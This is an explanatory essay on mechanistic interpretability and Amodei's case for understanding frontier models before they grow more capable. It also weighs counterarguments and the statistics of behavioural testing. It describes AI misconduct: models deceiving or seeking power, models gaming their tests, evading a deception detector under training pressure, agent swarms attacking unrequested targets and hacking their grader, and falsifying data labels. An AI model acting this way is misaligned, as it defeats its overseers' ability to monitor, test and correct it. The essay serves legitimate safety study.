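# Understanding Frontier AI Models Before AGI: The Case for Interpretability Research and the State of Its Methods

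## What is known and not known about how a trained model works

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and continues it one small piece at a time. Engineers write the code that trains and runs the model, but nobody writes the rules by which it turns a question into an answer. Those rules lie in billions of numbers that an automatic procedure sets during training, and the people who train the model usually cannot say what any one number is for. Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to identify a model's internal parts and how they work together.

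Much of the debate about this research concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It also concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which may follow them, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI differ, so two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

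Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all do interpretability research, as do smaller companies such as Goodfire, non-profits such as EleutherAI and FAR AI, and universities including MIT, Harvard and Tel Aviv. Most research on the internals of the largest commercial models comes from the companies that own them, because outsiders rarely have access to the numbers inside them.

### From a design to a trained model

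People do design part of a model, its architecture, which is the fixed plan of which calculations happen in which order. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, an architecture from 2017. The program splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, which all perform the same kind of arithmetic but with different multipliers. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. After the last layer, the program converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

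The multipliers are the model's weights, also known as parameters. They start out random, and a model with random weights produces gibberish. Training repeats one step a very large number of times. The program takes a passage of real text, computes the model's probabilities for the next token, and measures with a single number, the loss L, how badly those probabilities fit the token that actually comes next. Calculus then gives, for each weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The program moves each weight a small way in the opposite direction:

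w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a step size that the developers choose. This method is called gradient descent, and developers use refined versions of it that follow the same principle. The procedure contains no rules about grammar, chemistry or politeness, so whatever the trained model can do in those areas developed because some arrangement of weights lowered the loss.

Predicting text is the longest of several training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes them all for a model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The laboratory first trained the model on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then on long documents. Next, it fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and used reinforcement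 learning, in which the model produces answers and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The work took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. Larger models follow much the same outline. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are used to process any one token. Its initial training used 33 trillion tokens of text.

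### What developers know exactly

A developer knows a great deal about a trained model, with a precision that few other sciences achieve. The code specifies the architecture, the training procedure and the objective. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has it can record every intermediate number the model computes while producing an answer. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their arithmetic routines so that results match bit for bit between training and use. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues published the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the weights, so outsiders also have the full training recipe.

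A list of all the multiplications and additions that produced an answer is, in one sense, a complete explanation of it, but the list runs to billions of steps per token and doesn't show which of them mattered. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, attributes the difficulty to scale. Each word of a poem that a model writes depends on every word of the request, the words already written, a small random factor and the entire contents of the network. Nobody can hold all that in mind, and a summary tends to be either uninformative or still too long. People want a shorter account that identifies the few computations without which the answer would have been different and explains what those computations were doing. For most answers, no such account exists. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers, including his own company,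 have no precise idea why a model chooses certain words over others, or why a usually accurate model sometimes makes a mistake.

### Layers, neurons, activations and directions

Researchers who look for those shorter accounts need names for what goes on between input and output. For each token, a transformer carries a running list of numbers from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream. A layer takes the stream as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens, and the other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one token's stream at a time. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer number ℓ turns the old stream h(ℓ−1) into the new one h(ℓ) like this:

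h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at any point is therefore the sum of the token's original list and everything the layers so far have added. It carries the results of earlier layers to later ones but does no computing itself. It holds from a few hundred numbers per token in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This sum describes the standard design but is a simplification for some current models. DeepSeek-V4, for example, carries several such lists side by side and mixes them between layers.

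The MLP consists of neurons, each of which multiplies the numbers in the residual stream by its weights, adds up the results and, in the simplest version, replaces a negative total with zero. The final number is the neuron's activation. Researchers also use "activation" for any number, or list of numbers, that a model computes while processing an input, so the contents of the residual stream are activations too. Activations change with every input, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

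For example, suppose a toy model's stream has only two numbers and holds (7, −1) when it reaches a neuron with input weights 1 and 2. The neuron computes 1 × 7 + 2 × (−1) = 5. Its output weights are 0 and 0.4, so it adds 5 × (0, 0.4) = (0, 2) to the stream, which becomes (7, 1). If the total had been below zero, the neuron would have added nothing.

Now suppose that (7, 1) belongs to a request that the model goes on to decline. The stream holds (1, 5) on another request that it declines and (2, 2) on one that it answers. Adding 0.6 times the first number to 0.8 times the second gives scores of 5.0 and 4.6 for the declined requests and 2.8 for the answered one, so a cut-off at 4 separates them. A single cut-off on either number alone would not, because the answered request's value lies between the other two in both positions. The pair (0.6, 0.8) is a direction in activation space, the space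 of all possible streams. It defines a line through that space, and the score measures how far along the line a stream lies.

Researchers can also use directions in experiments. Five times the direction is (3, 4), and adding this to the answered request's stream changes it from (2, 2) to (5, 6) and raises its score to 7.8. If later layers use this direction to produce refusals, the model should now decline. Subtracting (3, 4) from the declined request's stream, (7, 1), leaves (4, −3), which scores exactly zero, and the model should now answer. Changing activations to change behaviour is called steering, and removing a part to see what the model loses is called ablation. In a real model, researchers have to find the direction first. A common way is to average the streams over many declined requests and subtract the average over many similar requests that the model answered.

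Researchers look for meaningful directions in the stream because the individual numbers in it need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with all the weights that read from or write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The hypothesis that meaningful properties correspond to directions has a good deal of support and some clear exceptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats it as an approximation that is useful in some settings. Later work on features and circuits builds on this hypothesis.

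### Grown, and visible

Chris Olah, another co-founder of Anthropic, often says that such systems are grown more than they are built. Amodei compares the process to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which determine roughly where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Similarly, a developer chooses the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms emerge from them. Barez and colleagues also write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The comparison fits the practice of interpretability research too. Emmanuel Ameisen, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, said on a podcast from the publisher O’Reilly that his team looks for parts that light up in different contexts and then switches them off to see what stops working, a method one would use to study a mouse but hardly ever a program.

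The comparison accurately describes where the mechanisms come from, but it misleads about access. A researcher with a model's weights can read every internal value, repeat a run under identical conditions, and change one value while leaving the rest alone, none of which a botanist can do with a plant. For this reason, Thomas Fel, who studied vision models as a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute before moving to Goodfire, objects to the common phrase "black box". He prefers "glass box", explaining in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." He was talking about models that process images, but the remark also applies to language models, because anyone with the files can print out their weights and activations. People who only use a model through a company's website don't have this access.

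Fel's correction matters for judging the research because it places the difficulty in interpreting activations. Researchers can already record them perfectly, so better recording tools would not help much.

### Five things that "understanding a model" can mean

People who argue about whether anyone understands these models are often asking for different things. A hypothetical example helps separate them. A user gives an assistant a woman's full name and asks for her home phone number, and the model replies that it is sorry but cannot provide it. The model may have given this reply because its training discouraged it from giving out private details, or because its weights hold no information about the woman.

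| Sense of "understanding" | The question it answers here |
|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | Will the model decline the next request of this kind? |
| Explaining one output | Which computation led to this refusal? |
| Detecting one property | Can activations reveal, across many requests, that the model is about to decline on privacy grounds? |
| Mapping most mechanisms | What are the model's main working parts, including those behind refusals, and how do they connect? |
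| Guaranteeing absence | Is there no input whatever on which the model would give out the number? |

Testers can predict a model's behaviour without knowing how it works internally. They could send a thousand such requests with different names, count 990 refusals and forecast the next reply with confidence. They would still not know why the model refuses, which matters when circumstances change. If the model is given a tool for searching phone directories, it may start to comply if it had refused for lack of information, but may not if it had refused to protect privacy. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Even an accurate forecast from past refusals does not meet that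 definition, because it uses no knowledge of the mechanisms.

To explain the single refusal, researchers would have to look inside the model. Ameisen describes what his team found when it asked a model about Michael Jordan and about an invented Michael Batkin. One group of neurons promotes "I don't know" by default, and other neurons switch that default off when a name is familiar enough. If the woman's name failed to trigger that switch, the model declined for lack of information. Researchers could test this explanation by forcing the "familiar name" neurons on and checking whether the model then produced a number, which would very likely be made up. The explanation might still be incomplete, since Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can identify a genuine cause and miss others that work alongside it. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, researchers would also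 have to examine that text, because it contains part of the cause of a refusal. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found in four such models that holding the written reasoning fixed greatly reduced the variation in whether the model refused.

An explanation of this refusal would not provide a detector for others either. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, ran an experiment close to the invented case. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests. In each set, one request was about something fictional or unsupported, one was for something real but sensitive, and two were near-copies that the model should answer. They then compared activations in six small models, three of them standard and three retrained to refuse on both grounds. Activations shifted in much the same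 direction when the models refused for lack of knowledge as when they refused for safety. The similarity between the two directions reached 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed best, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Signals specific to each reason separated sharply only in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that the models first commit to refusing and then specify the grounds.

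Son and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read one property from a model's activations. Probes trained on safety refusals distinguished them from answered requests with 82 to 86 per cent accuracy, and did about as well on refusals for lack of knowledge. Probes trained on lack-of-knowledge refusals scored about 95 per cent on their own kind but only 58 to 63 per cent on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. So if a team correctly attributed the phone-number refusal to missing information and built a detector from similar cases, it would detect refusals on privacy grounds poorly. The models had 7 to 9 billion weights and were tested on single questions, and the researchers kept only those sets on which all six models behaved as intended. Results could be even less clear on messier requests.

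A detector that worked everywhere would be useful but would still leave most of the model unexplained, as research on refusal shows. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes a 2024 experiment that seemed to settle how refusal works. Removing a single direction from the activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it produced refusals of harmless ones. Work in 2025 then found whole families of directions with the same effect. Another group found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the refusal, so a trick that gets a model to comply can leave the internal sign of harm in place. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), on how models respond to people who mention suicidal thoughts, also treats recognising harm and refusing as separable. The 2024 direction was real and worked for both detection and steering, but it was only one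 piece of the mechanism, and its success didn't show how much was missing.

Refusal is one of the most heavily studied behaviours, and a map of the whole model would have to cover thousands of others. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers in mechanistic interpretability do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, so there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model has been mapped.

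Guaranteeing that a model lacks a behaviour requires an even more complete understanding of it. Testing can show that a behaviour is present, but it cannot show that one is absent, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^250 possible requests of fifty tokens, far too many to test. Barez and colleagues therefore list verifying absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic analysis, but the first limitation they name is that such analysis is incomplete. An analysis that accounted for 95 per cent of what a model does with requests for personal details would be excellent for predicting or explaining ordinary refusals. But it could not guarantee that the model would never reveal the phone number, because the remaining 5 per cent could contain a path to it that some odd phrase activates.

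Researchers can sometimes check whether a model has memorised a particular fact, such as a number, without understanding how the trained model works. When the training data are public, as with Olmo 3, anyone can search them for the number, and if it does not appear, the model is very unlikely to have memorised it. Searching the data cannot show whether the model has acquired an ability or a tendency, such as a readiness to disclose private details when it encounters an odd phrase.

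## The argument for understanding models before they become more capable

Anyone who has a model's files can read every number in it, yet for most answers nobody can say which numbers mattered or why. Some researchers and company heads think this gap has to narrow before developers build much more capable models. The best-known case for that view is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which Amodei published in April 2025. He wrote an essay and not a formal proof, but his reasoning comes down to five premises:

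1. Models are opaque. Nobody can explain in any detail why a frontier model behaves as it does.
2. Tests from the outside cannot settle whether a capable model is deceptive.
3. Looking inside a model can supply the missing evidence.
4. Capability is advancing faster than understanding.
5. Effort and time spent now can change which arrives first.

If models are opaque and outside tests cannot expose a deceptive one, the developers of a very capable model may not know whether it is deceiving them. They could find out by looking inside the model, if the methods for doing so are ready by then. At the present pace the methods will not be ready, but more interpretability research or slower model development could make them ready in time. The conclusion is that developers should put heavy effort into interpretability now, and should have reliable ways of looking inside models before they deploy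 any that are much more capable than today's.

The argument also needs a premise about the stakes, because facts about models are not enough to establish what anyone should do. Amodei expects the coming systems to be central to the economy, technology and national security, and to act with so much autonomy that he finds it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. He means what he calls powerful AI, which he defines in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, and its owners could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This standard is more demanding than some definitions of AGI.

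Many people who want more money for interpretability are defending a weaker claim, that the world should do more of this research than it does now. This claim doesn't depend on capability outrunning understanding, since further research could be worth its cost even if the two were level. It also doesn't depend on outside tests failing, since looking inside a model could also help an engineer learn why an honest model keeps making the same mistake. From the five premises, it needs only the claims that models are still partly opaque, that looking inside yields some useful evidence, and that more effort yields more of it. Amodei makes this point when he writes that the matter is not all-or-nothing, because every advance adds something to the ability to diagnose problems. The weaker claim also requires a comparison with other uses of the same money and people, which none of the five premises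 provides.

The stronger conclusion is less secure because it fails if any one of its premises is false, and some of them are in tension. The methods have to work on future models, which will probably be larger and stranger than the ones researchers study now. The faster capability advances, the more extra effort researchers need to catch up, so strong evidence for premise 4 can weaken the case for premise 5.

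### What Amodei traces to opacity

Amodei's main concern is misalignment, where a model takes harmful actions that its developers did not intend. Training produces a model's mechanisms automatically, so a model could develop an ability to deceive people or an inclination to seek power without anyone intending it. Testers can question the model, as Anthropic's do, but Amodei compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which gives some information but not a reliable answer.

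Opacity also keeps the dispute about this danger unresolved. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that many experiments had shown models lying after somewhat artificial training, and that some models had done things in real use that looked vaguely like cheating on a test, but that nobody had found a model that had naturally developed a general intent to deceive in order to gain power. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and he sympathised with both reactions.

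His second worry is misuse. A model may have learned facts that would help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and developers train it to withhold them. Users get round that training with jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that the model complies anyway. The number of possible jailbreaks is huge, and developers can currently discover one only by trying it. Amodei suggests that people who could see inside a model might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge it has. This is the most ambitious promise in the essay. Blocking every jailbreak would require a guarantee that none remained, which even a nearly complete analysis of a model could not give. Blocking jailbreaks would also do little for models whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads one can strip out its safeguards.

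Opacity also prevents people from using AI for tasks that models might do well. Banks and operators of safety-critical equipment hold back because nobody can set firm limits on a model's errors, and a few errors could do great harm. Mortgage lenders are legally required to be able to explain their decisions, so they cannot use a model whose decisions are unexplainable. Amodei describes a related problem in science, where models have become good at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but the patterns behind the predictions often give biologists no insight.

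The last item on Amodei's list is whether AI systems are sentient, or may become so, and deserve some form of rights. A model's own reports are poor evidence because developers might accidentally train it to pretend that it is fine. Amodei thinks a detailed account of the model's computation would help philosophers with this question. If researchers found only superficial pattern-matching, moral concern would seem unlikely to be warranted, but computation similar to that in animal or human brains might be evidence in favour of it.

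The case for understanding models before they become more capable rests mostly on misalignment, and to a lesser extent on misuse, because either could cause harm before the research is done, and that harm could be hard to undo. Exclusion from high-stakes work is a good reason to do more interpretability research but a weak reason to finish it before models improve. A bank that cannot use a model for mortgages loses some business until someone solves the problem, but there is little other harm.

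### An MRI for models, and why training must not see the results

Anthropic's long-run aim is to give models something like a medical scan. Amodei described a scan that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit, and would also identify a model's general cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct the problems they found, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI before and after giving a drug. He thought such scans would likely become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models.

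In a footnote, Amodei adds that developers should treat interpretability as a test set for alignment. A test set is a group of examples that machine-learning researchers keep out of training and use only to measure the result. If those examples leak into the training data, a high score may mean only that the model has memorised them. The usual alignment methods, such as training on human ratings or on a written list of principles, correspond to the training set, and they might teach a model to appear aligned without being so. Analysing the model's internals can provide an independent check for this, but only if training has never rewarded the model for passing that check.

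A toy example shows how training could spoil the check. Suppose that the earlier toy model's direction, (0.6, 0.8), now serves as a detector for deception. The stream holds (0, 0) when the model is honest and (3, 4) when it is deceiving someone, so the detector reads 0 in one case and 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 in the other. The developers now add the detector's score s to the loss L, with a multiplier λ that sets how much it counts:

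L′ = L + λs

Gradient descent will push s down, either by making the model stop deceiving people or by changing the stream's value during deception to (4, −3), which the detector scores as 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Later layers can still pick up the signal if their weights shift to 0.8 and −0.6, because 3.2 + 1.8 is again 5. If deceptive answers earn better ratings than honest ones, the ordinary loss L is lower in the second case. The model would then deceive as much as before while the detector reads zero on everything.

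Amodei also warns that information from the test can leak into training more slowly, even if nobody puts the detector into the loss. Developers who scan a model, dislike the result, change the training and scan again are using the test to choose between models. Suppose that a company's training method always produces a deceptive model and that the scan misses deception one time in ten. If the company retrains until a model passes, and each miss is independent, the probability that one passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

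The comparison to medicine fits poorly here, because doctors can repeat an MRI without the tumour adapting to it, while each round of scanning and retraining favours models that pass the scan. Amodei does not call for a ban on training on internal signals, but he says developers should be "very hesitant" to do it in production and should not consult the scan too many times in one production run. Researchers could still experiment with such training on models that nobody will deploy. However, a developer who follows this advice may have to give up the most direct way of removing a fault that the scan has found.

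### Working through the dates

Amodei gave dates that make it possible to examine the race in premise 4. In April 2025, he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, meaning by some point between 2030 and 2035. He also thought powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

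Under the first two forecasts, powerful AI would arrive before a reliable scan. The gap would be more than two years if powerful AI came at the very end of 2027 and the scan in April 2030, and more than nine years if powerful AI came at the start of 2026 and the scan in April 2035.

Subtracting one range from the other makes the gap look more certain than it is. "As soon as 2026 or 2027" is an early possibility for powerful AI, while 5 to 10 years is the period within which Amodei thought a reliable scan was very likely. Powerful AI could come later than the first range, and a reliable scan could come sooner than the second. If powerful AI took until 2036, even a scan that took the full 10 years would be ready first. Still, his figures show that he saw a serious chance of powerful AI arriving before a reliable scan, which is enough to support his argument.

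Meeting the 2027 goal would largely close the gap. But Anthropic set that target for itself, and the date is about three years before the earliest one in its own chief executive's bet. The goal is also a lower standard than the full scan, because detecting "most model problems" would still miss some, and a well-hidden tendency to deceive could easily be among them. Checking whether the goal has been met would be hard too, since Amodei does not say how to count a model's problems.

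In 2025 he hoped America's lead over China could cover part of the gap. He estimated that export controls on chips could secure a lead of one or two years, and that democratic countries might "spend" part of it on strengthening interpretability. Even a full two-year delay would move the arrival of a powerful AI from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029, a few months before April 2030.

Amodei revised the first forecast in later essays. In January 2026, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he considered it likely if the long-running gains from adding computing power continued for only another year or two, which points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Over fourteen months, his dates moved about a year later, while his wording strengthened from "could" to "likely". If his forecast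 for interpretability still holds, powerful AI would arrive about 22 to 34 months before the earliest date for a reliable scan.

### Proof of danger, and the turn towards slowing down

Premise 5 concerns time as well as effort, and in 2025 Amodei had little hope of gaining time through an agreement to delay AI development. He doubted that even companies within democratic countries would slow down to address a risk, given how much money AI can make. He wrote that truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible", but no such evidence existed. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of such a "smoking gun", and counted this as another reason to invest in it.

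Evidence from inside a model might persuade people. When a model lies in an experiment, sceptics can reply that the experimenters set it up to lie. They would find it harder to dismiss a record of the model's activations showing that it had worked out the true answer and what its supervisors wanted to hear, then produced a falsehood to gain access to something. Finding such a record would also take much less than a full scan, because one well-established case of deliberate deception would be alarming however much of the model remained unexplained. A clean result is reassuring only if the method would have caught most problems.

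It is hard for a finding about a model's internals to be "well-established", though, because such findings need interpretation, and interpretations change. Within a year, for example, researchers revised the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Companies that stood to lose billions from a slowdown would have a strong incentive to question such a finding.

When Amodei did call for a slowdown, evidence from outside the models had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, he gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months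 a more capable, similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Nobody needed to read activations to see what those agents had done. Behaviour gave Amodei the decisive evidence before interpretability did, contrary to what he had expected. The incident also affected others, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who agreed that the industry needs to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The incident weakens the claim that interpretability is needed to prove danger, but those agents acted fairly openly. Premise 2 is about models that conceal their aims until they have more power, which would leave no such evidence.

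Over the same period, Amodei gave interpretability a smaller role. In April 2025 it was the subject of his essay and his main remedy, and he compared AI progress to a bus that people can steer but cannot stop. In September 2026 his main remedy was slower progress, and interpretability was one of four uses for the time gained. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the others as operational excellence, alignment, and better testing and evaluation, and adds that current interpretability methods remain limited. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He still regards looking inside as important, but none of the five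 headings in his outline for legislation mentions interpretability by name.

Amodei also revised his view of when extra time is useful. He thinks calls for a pause as early as 2023 made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight. Researchers cannot learn much about a dangerous ability until some model has at least a mild form of it, so the useful period for research lies between that point and the arrival of models that could do serious damage. That period may be short, and if Amodei is right, it has already begun.

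He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. Adding one to two years to his June dates would put powerful AI between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Only the end of that range reaches the earliest date in his 2025 bet. Anthropic has taken much smaller steps alone. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment. It also set a trial waiting period of 14 days before its researchers may use a newly trained model to work on the next one's capabilities, and moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety. A six-week delay makes little difference to a gap of 22 months or more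 unless other companies do much the same, and more than once.

A leading developer may not be able to improve the order in which understanding and capability arrive. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that its safety practices spread to competitors, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy draws other companies into a race to superintelligence along with any race to be responsible, and that even the best available safety practices are woefully inadequate. Anthropic's spending on interpretability helps understanding, but the company earns that money by selling increasingly capable models, and nobody has shown that the net effect is to close the gap between understanding and capability.

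### A version that does not depend on deception

In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, and Robert West argue that time is running out to keep AI intelligible to people, because its capabilities are growing faster than human understanding. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) describes their concern that people may come to depend on technologies they neither adequately understand nor effectively govern.

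The risk here is to human agency, people's ability to direct the systems that run their affairs, so the argument does not need premise 2. If outside tests improved enough to show that a model was perfectly honest, Amodei's chief reason for hurrying would disappear. But people could still be relying on the model to set interest rates or allocate hospital beds without being able to tell whether its reasons were good. If asked, the model would explain them honestly, but people might be unable to follow the explanation.

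According to TechRadar, Horvitz and West think people need to keep enough insight into AI models for meaningful oversight, but don't need to understand every line of code or every parameter. They consider partial understanding useful if it catches risks before they become too deeply embedded to undo. On this view, an MRI that finds most problems in a model would be welcome but not necessary.

Horvitz and West's reason for urgency also differs from Amodei's. They point out that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems in "recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding", as TechRadar quotes them. Performance may keep rising while people learn less and less about how it came about. The gap Amodei describes would close whenever interpretability caught up, even if that happened late. For Horvitz and West, being late could mean never catching up, because a society that had let machines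 redesign machines for ten years, and had organised its hospitals and banks around the results, might no longer have the experts or the freedom to reconsider. Their case does depend on a claim that Amodei's does not need, that people cannot properly govern what they do not understand.

### Drugs, brains and steam engines

People have safely used many things without knowing how they work. Doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of a mine in 1712, over a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines. Everyone relies on other people's brains, which no neuroscientist can explain in detail. If experience was a good enough guide in those cases, it may be good enough for AI.

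The examples do count against Amodei's claim that the present lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He gives more in his own footnotes, where he lists economies, snowflakes, human evolution and the development of the brain as systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. But the argument depends on outside tests failing for a particular kind of system, and the comparisons have to be judged on that point, because none of the five premises is a general rule against using what people do not understand.

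Drug trials work because a drug has the same effects in a trial as it has afterwards. A sufficiently capable and deceptive model might detect that it is being tested and behave better until the test ends, and then a thousand good results would be little evidence about the next case. Even with drugs, trials only find the effects that researchers look for. Thalidomide went on sale as a sedative in 1957, and thousands of children were born with severe defects before its maker withdrew it in 1961.

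People learned to make steam engines safer through accidents. Boilers burst and killed those nearby, and over the decades engineers and lawmakers responded with better valves and regular inspections. This approach works when failures are obvious and local, and when there is time to absorb the lesson before the next design arrives. A botnet across the whole internet would do damage far more widely than a burst boiler, and developers now replace their models within months. Still, the agents' attack on Hugging Face was an accident people could learn from in the old way. It did little economic damage, people noticed it, and it changed what at least two companies said they would do.

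Human brains are the most awkward comparison for defenders of the argument, because employers hire people without being able to scan them for deception. Societies manage this risk with references, audits, divided responsibilities and courts, and they have long experience of what people tend to want. AI systems, however, can work faster than people and be copied in huge numbers, and nobody has long experience of what goals they tend to have, if they have any. These differences weaken the comparison, but it still suggests that good institutions can make an opaque and sometimes dishonest system tolerable. That is a reason to spend money on safeguards that work without any understanding of the model.

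Horvitz and West have a weaker case against the comparison with brains or economies, since people depend on both and govern them imperfectly. Their best reply is that those systems change slowly enough for institutions to adjust, or at least change through decisions that people make. When AI systems refine other AI systems, there may be no person who made the relevant decision and could explain it.

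Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher, comes closest to making this objection. He told VentureBeat that interpretability is valuable as one of many tools for managing risk, but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. Aspirin supports the claim that it isn't necessary, since people could use the drug safely for most purposes before Vane discovered how it works. Interpretability isn't sufficient either, because developers could find a fault in a model's internals and have no way to repair it. Neither point conflicts with doing more interpretability research, and the history of engines tends to support such research, since engineers improved engines a great deal once they had a theory of heat. Kapoor's claim does conflict with the stronger conclusion that developers must have reliable internal checks before they build more capable models. If outside tests and other safeguards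 can contain a capable model that is trying to deceive its developers, he is right and developers need not wait. The histories of aspirin and engines cannot settle whether those safeguards would work, because drugs and engines don't try to deceive the people testing them.

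## Why behaviour and written reasoning may not be enough

People can watch what a model does and, with most current models, read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Amodei's second premise is that such evidence cannot settle whether a capable model is deceptive. Simple arithmetic shows how far this premise holds for behaviour. The premise is harder to defend for written reasoning, which has worked well as evidence and takes little effort to read.

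### What a clean test result establishes

Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen none can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

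(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, p comes to about 3/n. A hundred clean trials leave room for a failure rate of 3 per cent, and ten thousand leave room for 0.03 per cent.

For example, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. According to OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. The rule puts its failure rate in those runs at no more than 0.015 per cent. But in 10,000 runs of the baseline version of the task, Astra falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17 per cent, which is eleven times that limit. The limit for one version of the task therefore did not hold for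 a similar version.

A low limit on the failure rate can also allow many failures. If a model carries out ten million tasks a day, a rate of 0.015 per cent means 1,500 failures daily. To lower the limit to one in ten million, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

Those trials would have to be independent, and repeated runs of one task say little about other tasks. Suppose that a team sees no failure in six test environments, and that the environment largely decides whether the model misbehaves. Then n is 6, however often the team repeated each one, and the exact formula leaves room for failure in 39 per cent of environments. (The 3/n shortcut is too crude for so small a number.)

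OpenAI gets more variety by replaying real work. It had Astra use simulated tools to carry out 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. An AI monitor gave 34 of the runs one of its two highest severity ratings, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. None of Astra's runs got the top rating, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the same rule, the monitor would give that rating to at most about one task in 18,000. This limit doesn't cover plans the monitor failed to recognise.

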